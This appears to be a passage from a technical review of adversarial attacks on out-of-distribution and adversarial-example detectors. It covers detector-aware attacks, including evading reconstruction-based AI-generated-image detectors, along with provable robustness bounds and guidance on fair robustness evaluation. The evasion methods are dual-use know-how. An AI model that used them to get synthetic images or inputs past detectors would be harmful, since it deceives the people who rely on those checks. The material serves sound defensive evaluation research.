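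An attacker can likewise imitate a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detector using their own ID data, even with a smaller sample than the defender's. If the defender uses the 50th neighbour among 50,000 images, an attacker with 2,500 images can use the second or third. Full knowledge of such detectors therefore adds little to limited knowledge. A detector that is itself a trained network depends more on details that the data alone don't determine, as the 84% transfer rate suggests.

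### A detector that lost little to two partly informed attacks

Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, built a detector for residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input. The detector records the size of each correction and its angle to a fixed vector, then passes these numbers to a random forest trained on clean and attacked images. When trained on CIFAR-10 images and CW-attacked versions of them, the forest also separated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN's house numbers with 91.38% accuracy.

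Two attacks took the detector into account. In both, the attacker had the network's weights and started with CW images that fooled the network but not the detector.

The first attack used only queries. It treated the network and detector as one system that outputs either a class or "detected", and searched for an image that kept the wrong class. The search was limited to 50 iterations and 10,000 evaluations. It got 16.5% of 1,700 caught images past the detector, compared with 25.7% for a Mahalanobis detector. On a network trained to make smaller corrections, the figures were 6.8% and 12.9%.

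The second attacker also knew which numbers the forest reads. A query search on the forest found a list of numbers $z^*$ that it accepted. The attacker then looked for an image that produced similar numbers $D(x^*)$:

$$\min_{x^*}\;-L(x^*,y)+c_1\lVert D(x^*)-z^*\rVert+c_2\lVert x^*-x\rVert$$

The first term keeps the image misclassified, and the last term keeps it close to the original. This attack got 14% of previously caught images past the detector on the network with smaller corrections.

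Karkar and colleagues conclude that detection falls to 85% at worst. That fits the second attack, but the query attack reduced detection on the ordinary network to 83.5% or less.

Neither attacker made good use of what they knew. The query search did not use the network's gradients, although the attacker had its weights. The second attacker chose $z^*$ without checking that any image near the original could produce those numbers, so the target may have been unreachable. The second attack also required submitting lists of numbers directly to the forest, which someone who can only send images cannot do.

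A more natural attack would train a smooth neural network as a substitute for the forest, using the same numbers computed for the attacker's own clean and attacked images, and then use that network in the joint objective. Karkar and colleagues did not try this, though they expect that a method designed for random forests would do better than theirs. They attribute much of the difficulty to the forest, whose output changes in jumps and provides no gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* ends by urging researchers not to rely on methods that only stop gradient descent. The low success rates are therefore little evidence of how well the detector would resist an attacker with a good substitute.

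### Detectors built from public parts

Some detectors have few parameters to hide. Many image generators work on a compressed version of the image, using an autoencoder whose encoder $E$ compresses an image and whose decoder $G$ restores it. A generated image has already come out of the decoder, so the autoencoder tends to reproduce it more accurately than it does a photograph. Several detectors measure this reconstruction error and flag an image as generated if the error is low.

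Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked 300 generated images and left 100 photographs unchanged. The stronger of their two attacks used 20 steps of PGD to raise the error itself:

$$\max_{\delta}\;d\big(x+\delta,\;G(E(x+\delta))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

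Here $d$ is LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. The other attack moved the compressed version of the image as far as possible from its original position. The researchers made each set of attacked images once, without using any particular detector, and tested it on AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD. AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255.

This attacker knew much more than "without the target detector" suggests. AEROBLADE's score is the quantity $d(x,G(E(x)))$ that the stronger attack raises. Someone who generated an image with an open model also has that model's autoencoder. Against AEROBLADE, they lack only the threshold and the list of other autoencoders the defender may be using. Demchenko and colleagues describe this as natural white-box access.

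They also tested attackers who guess wrong about the detector. Attacking one autoencoder still harmed detectors that used another, though the effect was strongest on detectors that used the attacked one. Replacing LPIPS with the average squared pixel difference made the attack considerably weaker, and it failed against HFI and RDD when those detectors used only the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 2. RDD's full version also checks how accurately the generator can remove noise from the compressed image, which the main tests left out. This check became better at detecting attacked images as the changes grew, because neither attack targeted it. An attacker who knew about it could presumably add it to the loss.

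The study supports the argument that published weights amount to full access for attackers with open models. Demchenko and colleagues expect less success with images from proprietary generators, whose autoencoders are not public. Publishing a classifier's weights likewise reveals only the parts of a detector that use those weights. A separately trained detector can still be secret, in which case the attacker has to imitate it.

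### Whether the detector usually stays hidden

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, defend testing against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. Their detector converts a classifier's hidden layers into something like a sentence and gives it to a small text classifier, which labels it clean or attacked. They assume the attacker has the image classifier, because the best designs are common knowledge and an attacker can copy an unknown one through queries. They call an attacker with no knowledge of the detector the typical case, arguing that the detector is hard to copy because outsiders generally can't see its results.

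However, in their own design the system acts on those results. If the detector flags an image, the system withholds the classifier's decision, such as opening a door after face recognition. An attacker with the classifier can compute what it would have decided. If the classifier would have opened the door but the door stays shut, the detector probably flagged the image. Each attempt therefore gives the attacker one yes-or-no answer, which is all the query attack on the transport detector needed.

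The argument is stronger where flags go to a reviewer and the attacker sees no change, or where the system blocks a person after a few attempts. Even then, it only rules out attacks that depend on querying the system. Someone who knows the published method and has similar data can still train a substitute without contacting the system.

Wang and colleagues consider a leak through a compromised server or a rogue employee. They call it relatively rare but don't estimate how often it happens. To test that case, they ran PGD at 8/255 for 20 steps, alternating between the classifier's loss and the detector's. The detector caught 50.67% of the attacked images. After five rounds of training on new attacks, it caught 95.74%. They conclude that it withstands white-box attacks.

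Another result casts doubt on that conclusion. When the attack used only the detector's loss, the retrained detector still caught 93.04% of the images. Yet those images had started out clean, and the attack's only purpose was to make the detector accept them, so leaving them unchanged would probably have worked far better. The attack must have followed poor gradients or the wrong objective, so we can't use it to judge what a competent insider would achieve.

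Miller and colleagues also tested mainly with attackers who were unaware of the detector, but said that their defence didn't specifically rely on secrecy. They acknowledged that an attacker who knows both the classifier and the detector is difficult to stop. They also pointed out that tests often give the attacker the input's correct label, which someone who intercepts another person's image may not know. Without the label, an attacker who changes the classifier's answer may accidentally correct a wrong one. Not knowing the label doesn't hinder someone who submits their own OOD input, since no label is right for it.

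### Whether real attackers compute gradients

A separate objection concerns what attackers do in practice. Its best-known statement is "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", by Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and academia. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack.

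*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for systems that look for intruders in network traffic. Attackers have no access to the model's gradients, and such systems aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries. The model's input features also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. The paper considers blind changes, which an attacker can make without having the model or querying it, the most practical attack.

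The absence of known cases is evidence about past attacks, and a defender with little money should deal with blind changes first. It is weaker evidence about future attacks. A successful evasion may go unnoticed, and attackers have no reason to compute gradients while simpler methods work. If a new detector stops the simpler methods, attackers will have a reason to try harder ones.

The argument that traffic features depend on each other is different, because this dependence limits what an attacker can change, however much they know. A tester can build this limit into the attack, as the attacks on PDF files did by only adding keywords, and still give the attacker full knowledge.

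An attacker can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker who uses fuzzing, which means trying many altered inputs and keeping those that work. The search is the same as in the paper's gradient-based attack, except that it chooses what to try next at random instead of using the gradient. The gradient makes each guess better, so an attacker without it needs more computing time or more queries. Whether this protects a system depends on how many attempts the attacker gets.

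*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) questions the standard threat model more broadly. Most research measures how many altered test images a model still classifies correctly, but according to the paper, it is unclear how this applies to deployed systems. The paper also notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. Even if a detector passed every test in this report, an attacker could therefore still get into the system another way.

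### How likely an attack is, and how much a detector guarantees

Much of this dispute comes from combining two questions. How often informed attackers turn up depends on who has something to gain and what access they have. How well the detector works when one does turn up depends on the detector, the allowed changes and the false-alarm rate. If a share $a$ of attacks comes from informed attackers, the overall success rate is

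$$(1-a)\,r_{\text{unaware}}+a\,r_{\text{aware}}$$

The measured rates for the TriScore detector on the Swin-T classifier were 16.3% for the unaware attack and 99.3% for the informed one. The overall rate is 17.1% if one attack in a hundred is informed and 57.8% if half are. Surveys of real attackers help estimate $a$, and detector-aware tests help estimate $r_{\text{aware}}$. Evidence that $a$ is small can justify deploying TriScore against ordinary attacks, but it doesn't lower the 99.3% rate for informed attacks.

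A low $a$ also supports the view that OOD detection need not mainly aim to resist informed attacks, but it is not evidence that a detector is secure against white-box attacks, which depends only on $r_{\text{aware}}$. Wang and colleagues make both kinds of claim, but their argument that detectors usually stay hidden is relevant only to how often the white-box case arises.

The share $a$ can also change after a detector goes into use, but a defender usually chooses the detector before then. One skilled person can write an attack that many others run. Demchenko and colleagues have released the code for theirs, so a person trying to pass off a generated image as a photograph can now run the attack without understanding gradients.

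## What can be proved about detection under attack

An attack's measured success rate is only a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve, because a better attack may exist. A proof covers every attack of a stated kind, including those that nobody has tried. It can set a limit that no such attack exceeds, or show that some form of evasion must exist.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

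In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) treats a classifier and its detector as one system that outputs either a class or "reject". The system is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an input $x$ with label $y$ if it outputs $y$ on $x$ and either $y$ or "reject" on every other input within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything.

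From any such system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at $\epsilon/2$. Given an input $\hat x$, it works as follows:

1. If the system assigns $\hat x$ a class, output that class.
2. Otherwise, search the inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the system accepts, and output its class.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. The search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different accepted input $x'$, but the triangle inequality gives

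$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

Within that distance the system outputs only $y$ or "reject", so $x'$ has the right label.

A number line illustrates the halving. Let the clean input be at 0 and $\epsilon$ be 8. If the attacker moves the input to 4, the search covers 0 to 8, where every accepted point has the right label. If the attacker moves it to 5, the search must extend 5 in each direction to be sure of including the clean input, so it also covers 8 to 10, where an accepted point may have the wrong label.

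The converse also holds. A classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ becomes a detector robust at $\epsilon$ if it rejects every input that has a differently classified input within $\epsilon/2$. If an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\epsilon$, the midpoint between $x$ and the moved input is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so the detector rejects the moved input if the classifier gives it any other label.

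### Checking published claims

The theorem lets us compare claims about detectors with results for classifiers, which researchers have tested for longer. A claim of 90% robust accuracy for a detector on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies that a classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%.

The implied classifier would be extremely slow, since step 2 requires a search through a deep network's inputs. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether slow robust classifiers are easier to build than fast ones, but sees little sign that they are. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that a lack of data limits these classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. The construction uses no additional training data.

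Most papers on detectors report error rates instead of robust accuracy, so Tramèr computes a lower bound on robust accuracy by subtracting three error rates from 100%: the share of clean inputs flagged, the share of attacks missed, and the classifier's ordinary error. A 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues flagged 20% of clean CIFAR-10 images and missed 19% of attacks at an $L_2$ budget of 4, and its classifier had a 5% error rate. These rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier at a budget of 2 had a robust accuracy of 10%.

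Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier better than the best known. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for five of the 14.

| Detector | Data and measure | Budget | Claimed, with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 20/255 | At least 81 | 59 |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 4.0 | At least 56 | 10 |
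| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 1.7 | At least 90 | 66 |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 2.7 | At least 43 | 36 |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 8/255 | At least 66 | 79 |

The detector by Roth and colleagues passed the check, yet the 2020 re-tests reduced its detection rate to zero, so passing doesn't show that a detector withstands attack. A detector that fails may still be a real breakthrough, but failing is a good reason to suspect that its designers tested it with too weak an attack. Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr reads their results as claims about all attacks, which may be more than some designers intended. The comparison figures date from about 2021, so anyone using the check now needs current ones.

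Certified accuracies, which are mathematically guaranteed, fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%.

### When the question is ID or OOD

The theorem applies directly when an OOD detector guards against hidden misclassification, with a flag as the "reject" output. The attacker's other goals, an accepted OOD input and a false alarm, involve no class labels. Tramèr doesn't treat them, but a similar argument works. Take any detection score $S$ and define a slower one that uses the highest score nearby:

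$$S'(z)=\max_{\lVert u-z\rVert\le\epsilon/2}S(u)$$

If an attacker moves an ID input $x$ by up to $\epsilon/2$ to $z$, then $x$ is one of the points $u$, so $S'(z)$ is at least the clean score $S(x)$. If the attacker moves an OOD input by up to $\epsilon/2$, every $u$ is within $\epsilon$ of the original. $S'(z)$ then can't exceed the highest score that an attack on $S$ could reach with the full budget. Comparing each ID input with each OOD input gives

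$$\text{AUROC}(S';\text{ both attacked at }\epsilon/2)\;\ge\;\text{AUROC}(S;\text{ OOD attacked at }\epsilon)$$

If a detector protects only the OOD side at 8/255, there is therefore a slow detector that protects both sides at 4/255. ATD, the adversarially trained detector described earlier, had a measured AUROC of 86.2% with OOD images attacked at 8/255. If that is the true worst case, a slow detector exists with at least 86.2% when both sides are attacked at 4/255. ATD itself had 94.3% on clean images and 69.3% with both sides attacked at 8/255, so 86.2% at half the budget would be unsurprising, and the claim passes the check. A claim of 99% would fail it. The check is less informative here than for classifiers, because fewer researchers have tried to break the results it uses for comparison.

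### Confidence far from the data

Some proofs establish a failure, such as the earlier result that a ReLU network's confidence in some class approaches 1 as its input is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$. Hein and colleagues proved this for almost every starting input, assuming only that no two classes' logits have the same slope within a linear region.

Dividing the logits by a temperature, as ODIN does, only delays this. Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 0.5 for each unit of $\alpha$. The top probability reaches 99.995% at $\alpha=20$ without temperature scaling, and at $\alpha=20{,}000$ with a temperature of 1,000. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help, because the model is highly confident on these.

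The cause is the network's design, and other designs avoid it. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$, one for each training example $x_l$. Far from all the examples every term is nearly zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues show that the confidence is at most $1/K+\eta$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest example satisfies

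$$r^2\ge\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\eta)}$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With ten classes, $\gamma=1$ and $A=10$, confidence is at most 15% beyond a distance of about 1.8. For ReLU networks, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* adds an extra class that provably dominates the original ones far from the data.

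The failure and its repair matter little for an attacker who can make only small changes, because that attacker stays close to the starting image. A method called CCU has confidence that provably decreases on inputs far from the data. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) attacked it in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, using CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data. Changes of at most 0.01 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its AUROC from 97.1% to 14.8%.

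### Certificates around OOD inputs

Protection against small changes needs a bound on the detector's score everywhere within the budget. Bitterwolf and colleagues compute one by interval bound propagation. Each pixel starts as an interval, its value plus or minus $\epsilon$, and the method works out an interval for every number in the next layer, then the next. For a layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, the upper and lower ends are

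$$\overline z=W_+\overline x+W_-\underline x+b,\qquad\underline z=W_+\underline x+W_-\overline x+b$$

where $W_+$ keeps the positive weights and $W_-$ the negative ones. A ReLU then replaces any negative end with zero.

The bounds are always valid but can be loose. Suppose pixel $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and pixel $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4. One unit computes $2x_1-x_2$, which ranges from 0.4 to 1.0, and another computes $x_1+x_2$, which ranges from 0.6 to 1.0. If the next layer subtracts the second from the first, the method gives an upper bound of $1.0-0.6=0.4$. The difference is $x_1-2x_2$, which is at most $0.6-2(0.2)=0.2$. The method's bound is higher because it uses each unit's range separately, ignoring that both units depend on the same pixels.

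GOOD, the training method of Bitterwolf and colleagues, lowers the resulting upper bound on confidence for a large collection of outliers. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the trained CIFAR-10 network provably gives no class more than 22.7% confidence at any point within a budget of 0.01. With ten classes, the highest confidence cannot be below 10%.

To summarise a whole test set, they compute a guaranteed AUROC, which gives each OOD image the highest score that the bound allows. The true worst case lies between two numbers that a tester can compute:

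$$\text{guaranteed AUROC}\;\le\;\text{worst-case AUROC}\;\le\;\text{AUROC under a particular attack}$$

With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, a CIFAR-10 network trained without the bound had a clean AUROC of 92.9% and a guaranteed AUROC of zero. Applying the bound to the easiest 80% of the training outliers lowered the clean AUROC to 85.6% and raised the guaranteed AUROC to 42.3%. Applying it to all of them gave a clean AUROC of 70.0% and a guaranteed AUROC of 54.2%. The outlier collection still contained some pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes, so forcing low confidence on every outlier also lowered confidence on normal images.

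Classification accuracy fell much less. The 80% version of GOOD classified 90.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 71.2% for a network trained with interval bounds to certify its classifications at 2/255. GOOD's task is easier because its guarantee doesn't cover ID images.

### Separating the certificate from the classifier

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid most of the remaining cost by certifying a separate, smaller network. Their method, ProoD, trains this network to estimate $p(\text{in}\mid x)$, the probability that an input is ID. An ordinary classifier supplies the class probabilities for ID inputs, and ProoD mixes them with equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

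$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,\text{in})\,p(\text{in}\mid x)+\frac{1}{K}\big(1-p(\text{in}\mid x)\big)$$

The classifier's probability can't exceed 1, even if an attacker controls it completely. The highest confidence within the budget is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}p(\text{in}\mid x')$$

With ten classes, if interval bounds show that $p(\text{in}\mid x')$ stays below 0.2, confidence stays below 28%. The classifier doesn't need to be certified, so it can have any design. Because the small network's output weights are all negative, confidence also provably approaches $1/K$ far from the data.

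The table gives each method's results in per cent, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the OOD data. The attacks change only OOD images, with a perturbation budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255).

| Method | Classification accuracy | Clean AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
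| ATOM | 93.6 | 94.4 | 0.0 | 24.1 |
| ACET (PGD on outliers) | 93.4 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| GOOD, 80% version | 87.4 | 90.8 | 43.4 | 76.8 |
| ProoD's small network alone | – | 72.6 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| ProoD | 95.0 | 98.3 | 53.3 | 54.1 |

ProoD's guaranteed and attacked figures differ by less than a point here, and by at most 1.4 points on any OOD collection in the study. A better attack could therefore do almost no further damage, which running more attacks could not have established. For GOOD the gap is 33 points, and the worst case could lie anywhere between the two figures.

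A robustness figure that is measured but not proved can be unstable. ACET's AUROC under attack on this pair of datasets was 88.0% in the tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, but 4.6% here, with a different network and different training outliers. Meinke and colleagues found that training ACET and ATOM sometimes produced almost no robustness.

The certificates offer weak protection. A guaranteed AUROC of 53.3% is barely better than guessing. It is also lower than the small network's guarantee alone, because the bound assumes the classifier is completely confident on the OOD image but uses its real confidence on each ID image. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC on SVHN was 19.7%, and an attack lowered the actual AUROC to 19.8%, so the bound is nearly exact and the detector does fail there. Meinke and colleagues also report that no method of the time, including theirs, could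 give a useful bound on FPR95 under attack, so at the usual threshold the proofs don't rule out an attacker who gets nearly every OOD image accepted.

Easier tasks allow much stronger guarantees. With SVHN's house numbers as the ID data and a budget of 0.03, GOOD guaranteed an AUROC of at least 97.3% for detecting CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and pictures of classrooms.

### Directions that leave the detector's output unchanged

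In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about when evasion must be possible in systems that combine several sensors. A detector checks whether the readings agree, and a second model uses them for a task such as judging whether a cooler is failing. The attacker controls some of the sensors.

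Suppose a detector checks the difference between two thermometers and the task uses their sum. An attacker who raises both readings by 5 degrees changes the sum by 10 degrees without changing the difference. The theorem generalises this to nonlinear, learned models. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the detector's internal measurements with respect to the attacker's controls, and let $u$ be the gradient of the task's output with respect to those controls. If $u$ has a component in a direction $v$ with $Jv=0$, and the rank of $J$ is constant nearby, the attacker can follow a path along which the detector's output stays exactly constant while the task's output changes.

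If no such direction exists, the least detector evidence needed per unit of change in the task is

$$\Gamma=\min_{u^\top b=1}\lVert Jb\rVert=\frac{1}{\sqrt{u^\top(J^\top J)^{\dagger}u}}$$

with the measurements scaled by their normal variation ($\dagger$ denotes a pseudoinverse). In the two-dimensional example used earlier, $J=\text{diag}(1,10)$ and $u=(1,3)$, so $\Gamma\approx0.96$. Raising the logit by 2 must produce a squared distance of at least 3.67. The detector's threshold was 9.21, so it could never have stopped an attacker with no limit on the size of the change.

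On data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels, one detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. But for 64.7% of the combinations of task and one to four attacked channels, there was a direction that changed the task's output but, to first order, not the detector's. The detector made only eight measurements. An attacker with four channels had as many controls as that, and one with five or more would have had more. A version of the detector that kept all 85 measurements had no such direction.

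The result is local, so it doesn't guarantee a successful attack of useful size. Chebolu and colleagues therefore searched for complete attacks in 680 held-out cases. In 94 of those cases, they found an attack that made the task's output falsely reassuring without triggering an alarm. Their margin $\Gamma$ was useful for choosing which sensors to check first but correlated only weakly with harm across all the attacks.

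The theorem also applies to image detectors. Each standard OOD score is a single number, while a small colour image has 3,072 pixel values. Unless the score's gradient is zero or exactly parallel to the gradient of the gap between two logits, some small change to the image alters the gap and leaves the score constant. A series of such changes may move the image into another class. For example, logits of (6, 3, 0) and (3, 6, 0) give the same energy score and the same top probability, but different predicted classes. This doesn't establish whether an image with the second set of logits lies within the budget, which requires an attack or a certificate.

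### A limit taken from physics

A detector can have a provable limit without a certified network if it checks something that the attacker can't change. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) protects a maintenance system in which one model predicts from sensor readings how many more cycles an engine will run, and a language model then uses that prediction to schedule work. The attacker slightly alters the readings to make a healthy engine appear close to failure or to hide a real fault.

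Remaining life never increases, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle. The monitor carries an engine's last 30 accepted predictions forward at that rate and uses their median as the expected value. It flags a new prediction that is too far below or above this value. If the expected value is 80 cycles and the tolerance is 15, an attack that lowers the prediction below 65 triggers a flag, however the attacker changed the readings.

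The table gives results, in per cent, on simulated jet-engine data. The fixed attack adds the same change to every set of readings. The informed attacker knows each defence's threshold and stays within it. The last two columns give the share of healthy cases in which the attack produces a false maintenance alarm.

| Defence | Normal cases flagged | Fixed attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
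| None | 0 | 70.2 | – |
| Adversarial training | – | 3.7 | 48.5 |
| Mahalanobis detector | 1.9 | 0.0 | 50.4 |
| Physical limit | 2.7 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

The Mahalanobis detector flagged every case under the fixed attack, so a tester who stopped there would have preferred it to the physical limit. An attacker who knew its threshold evaded it in all 1,000 cases tried, changing the prediction by a median of 54.1 cycles, and caused a false alarm in 50.4%. The 50.4% comes from a search, so a better attack might raise it. Arunkumar and colleagues calculated the 4.6% for the physical limit exactly, because the predictions it accepts form a single interval and the attacker's best choice is one end of that interval.

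The proof limits only how far an attacker can move a prediction in one step, and it assumes that the accepted history has not been tampered with. An attacker can corrupt that history, because each altered prediction that passes is added to it and shifts the baseline for the next check. By altering predictions a little more every cycle, an attacker produced false alarms in 63.8% of healthy cases.

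### The budget, the kind of change and the outliers

A certificate also depends on its budget. ProoD's figures above are for a budget of about 2.6/255, a third of that used in most attacks on CIFAR-10. A very large budget makes any guarantee impossible. Raghuram and colleagues claimed robustness on MNIST at an $L_2$ budget of 8.9, but Tramèr points out that the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit is much smaller. An attacker with this budget can replace one digit with another.

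The guarantees depend on the kind of change as well as its size. Those of GOOD and ProoD assume a limit on how far each pixel value moves, so they don't cover an attacker who rotates the image or puts a sticker over part of it. Tramèr's theorem holds for any true distance, but the usual measure of a sticker, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, isn't one. Two small stickers in opposite corners don't combine into one sticker of twice the size, so the measure violates the triangle inequality, which the proof requires.

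A guaranteed AUROC covers only the OOD images for which someone computed the bound, and an attacker can start from others. On CIFAR-10, ProoD separated smooth random noise from normal images with a clean AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 98.3% for house numbers. Its guaranteed AUROC was 38.2% on the noise and 53.3% on the house numbers, and an actual attack on the noise lowered the AUROC to 38.8%. A defender who used clean AUROC to prioritize outliers would have ranked the noise near the bottom.

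## What a fair evaluation does and reports

Few detectors come with a useful certificate, so most claims about them rest on attacks that a tester designed and ran. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* explains how to run such attacks and tell when they have failed. The paper offers a checklist but warns against following it mindlessly, because some useless defences would probably pass every item and some of the strongest known defences fail some items.

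### The procedure

For an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, a fair test has six steps:

1. State the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget.
2. Set the threshold on in-distribution (ID) data that played no part in fitting the detector.
3. Write a loss based on the detector's own score, and add the classifier's loss if the attacker wants a misclassification.
4. Run the attack with several values of $\lambda$, enough steps and several random starting points.
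5. Keep the attacker's best result for each input.
6. Look for signs that the attack failed. If there are any, change the loss and return to step 3.

The first step makes the claim testable. Without a stated attack budget, either no experiment can refute "this detector withstands attack" or a trivial one can. Anyone who re-tests the claim must also stay within that budget. If the detector's designers claim robustness to changes of at most 1.5 in $L_2$ distance, a successful attack that exceeds this limit is useful but doesn't refute their claim.

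A tester who has run the full-knowledge attack can add a limited-knowledge result with little extra work. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* fitted a second Mahalanobis detector on separate data and tested it on the images made to evade the first. The second detector also missed all of them, so the attacker needed to know only what kind of detector was in use.

Stoica and colleagues held out 10% of the ID data to set the threshold. Setting it on the same data used to fit the detector can make it badly wrong, as happened with the detector that flagged 77% of normal images. A small held-out set can also make the threshold inaccurate. With 200 held-out examples and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the true rate will usually be between about 2.5% and 8.5%.

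The source of the held-out data can matter more than the amount. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on curated instructions, false alarms on real users' prompts exceeded the target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chat model. They also calibrated the MTK detector on equally small samples of real users' prompts. Its false-alarm rate was lower, so sample size didn't explain the difference.

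The loss in step 3 has to suit the detector. *HALO* (2025) gives the example of maximum softmax probability, where the attack moves the output probabilities away from equality to get an OOD input accepted and towards equality to get an ID input flagged. For less familiar detectors, Tramèr and colleagues first read the paper and source code for reasons the defence might fail. They then built a loss, chose a way to minimise it, and used what they learned from each attempt to design the next.

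*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that gradient attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet should converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although attacking one defence took a million. It recommends at least ten random starting points.

### Signs of a failed attack

These checks, mostly from the same guidelines, help to tell a good detector from a bad attack.

| What the tester does | What a working attack shows | Likely fault otherwise |
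|---|---|---|
| Raises the budget | Success climbs to 100% | Flat loss, masked gradients or a bad $\lambda$ |
| Doubles the number of steps | Success hardly changes | Too few steps, or steps too small |
| Compares it with a one-step attack | Many steps do better | Steps too large, or an error in the code |
| Compares it with random noise and attacks that use only queries | Gradients do better on nearly every input | Masked gradients |
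| Removes the defence, or fixes its random numbers | Success is close to 100% | An error in the attack itself |

The budget check has an exact limit for images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any image into the same plain grey. A detector must give identical images the same score, so its AUROC can't exceed 50% when the attacker may change both ID and OOD images by that much. A higher AUROC proves that the attack didn't find the most damaging changes the budget allows.

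A fair evaluation compares gradient attacks with query-only attacks input by input. If a gradient attack succeeds on 60% of images and a query attack on 40%, the averages are in the expected order, but the query attack may have succeeded on images where the gradient attack failed. Those images show where to improve the gradient attack.

Testers should also report how often each attack fools the classifier before they report how well the detector catches that attack, as Lorenz and colleagues do. In their tests on CIFAR-10, masked PGD fooled the classifier only 68.06% of the time, so a detection score computed over all the altered images would include many that did not fool the classifier.

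Later researchers automated some of these checks. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, defined six warning signs that a program can compute while the attack runs. One tests whether the attack has finished. If $\hat L_t$ is the lowest loss found up to step $t$, the program computes the share of the total improvement that came in the last ten of $n$ steps:

$$D=\frac{\hat L_{n-10}-\hat L_n}{\hat L_0-\hat L_n}$$

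It raises a warning if $D$ is 1% or more. If the loss fell from 5 to 1 overall and from 1.2 to 1 in the last ten steps, $D$ is 5% and the attack needs more steps.

Another warning sign exposed a fault in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, which returned the last image of the search even if it had failed and an earlier one had succeeded. On one defence, the original attack had found and discarded a successful image for 23% of inputs. The same fault can affect tests of detectors, because a search can find an image that the detector accepts and then move on to one that it flags.

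Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to two published detectors. In both cases, the original attack had stopped too early and followed the gradients poorly. Fixing these faults reduced the share of images that the defended system handled correctly from 77% to 1% for one detector and from 75% to 3% for the other.

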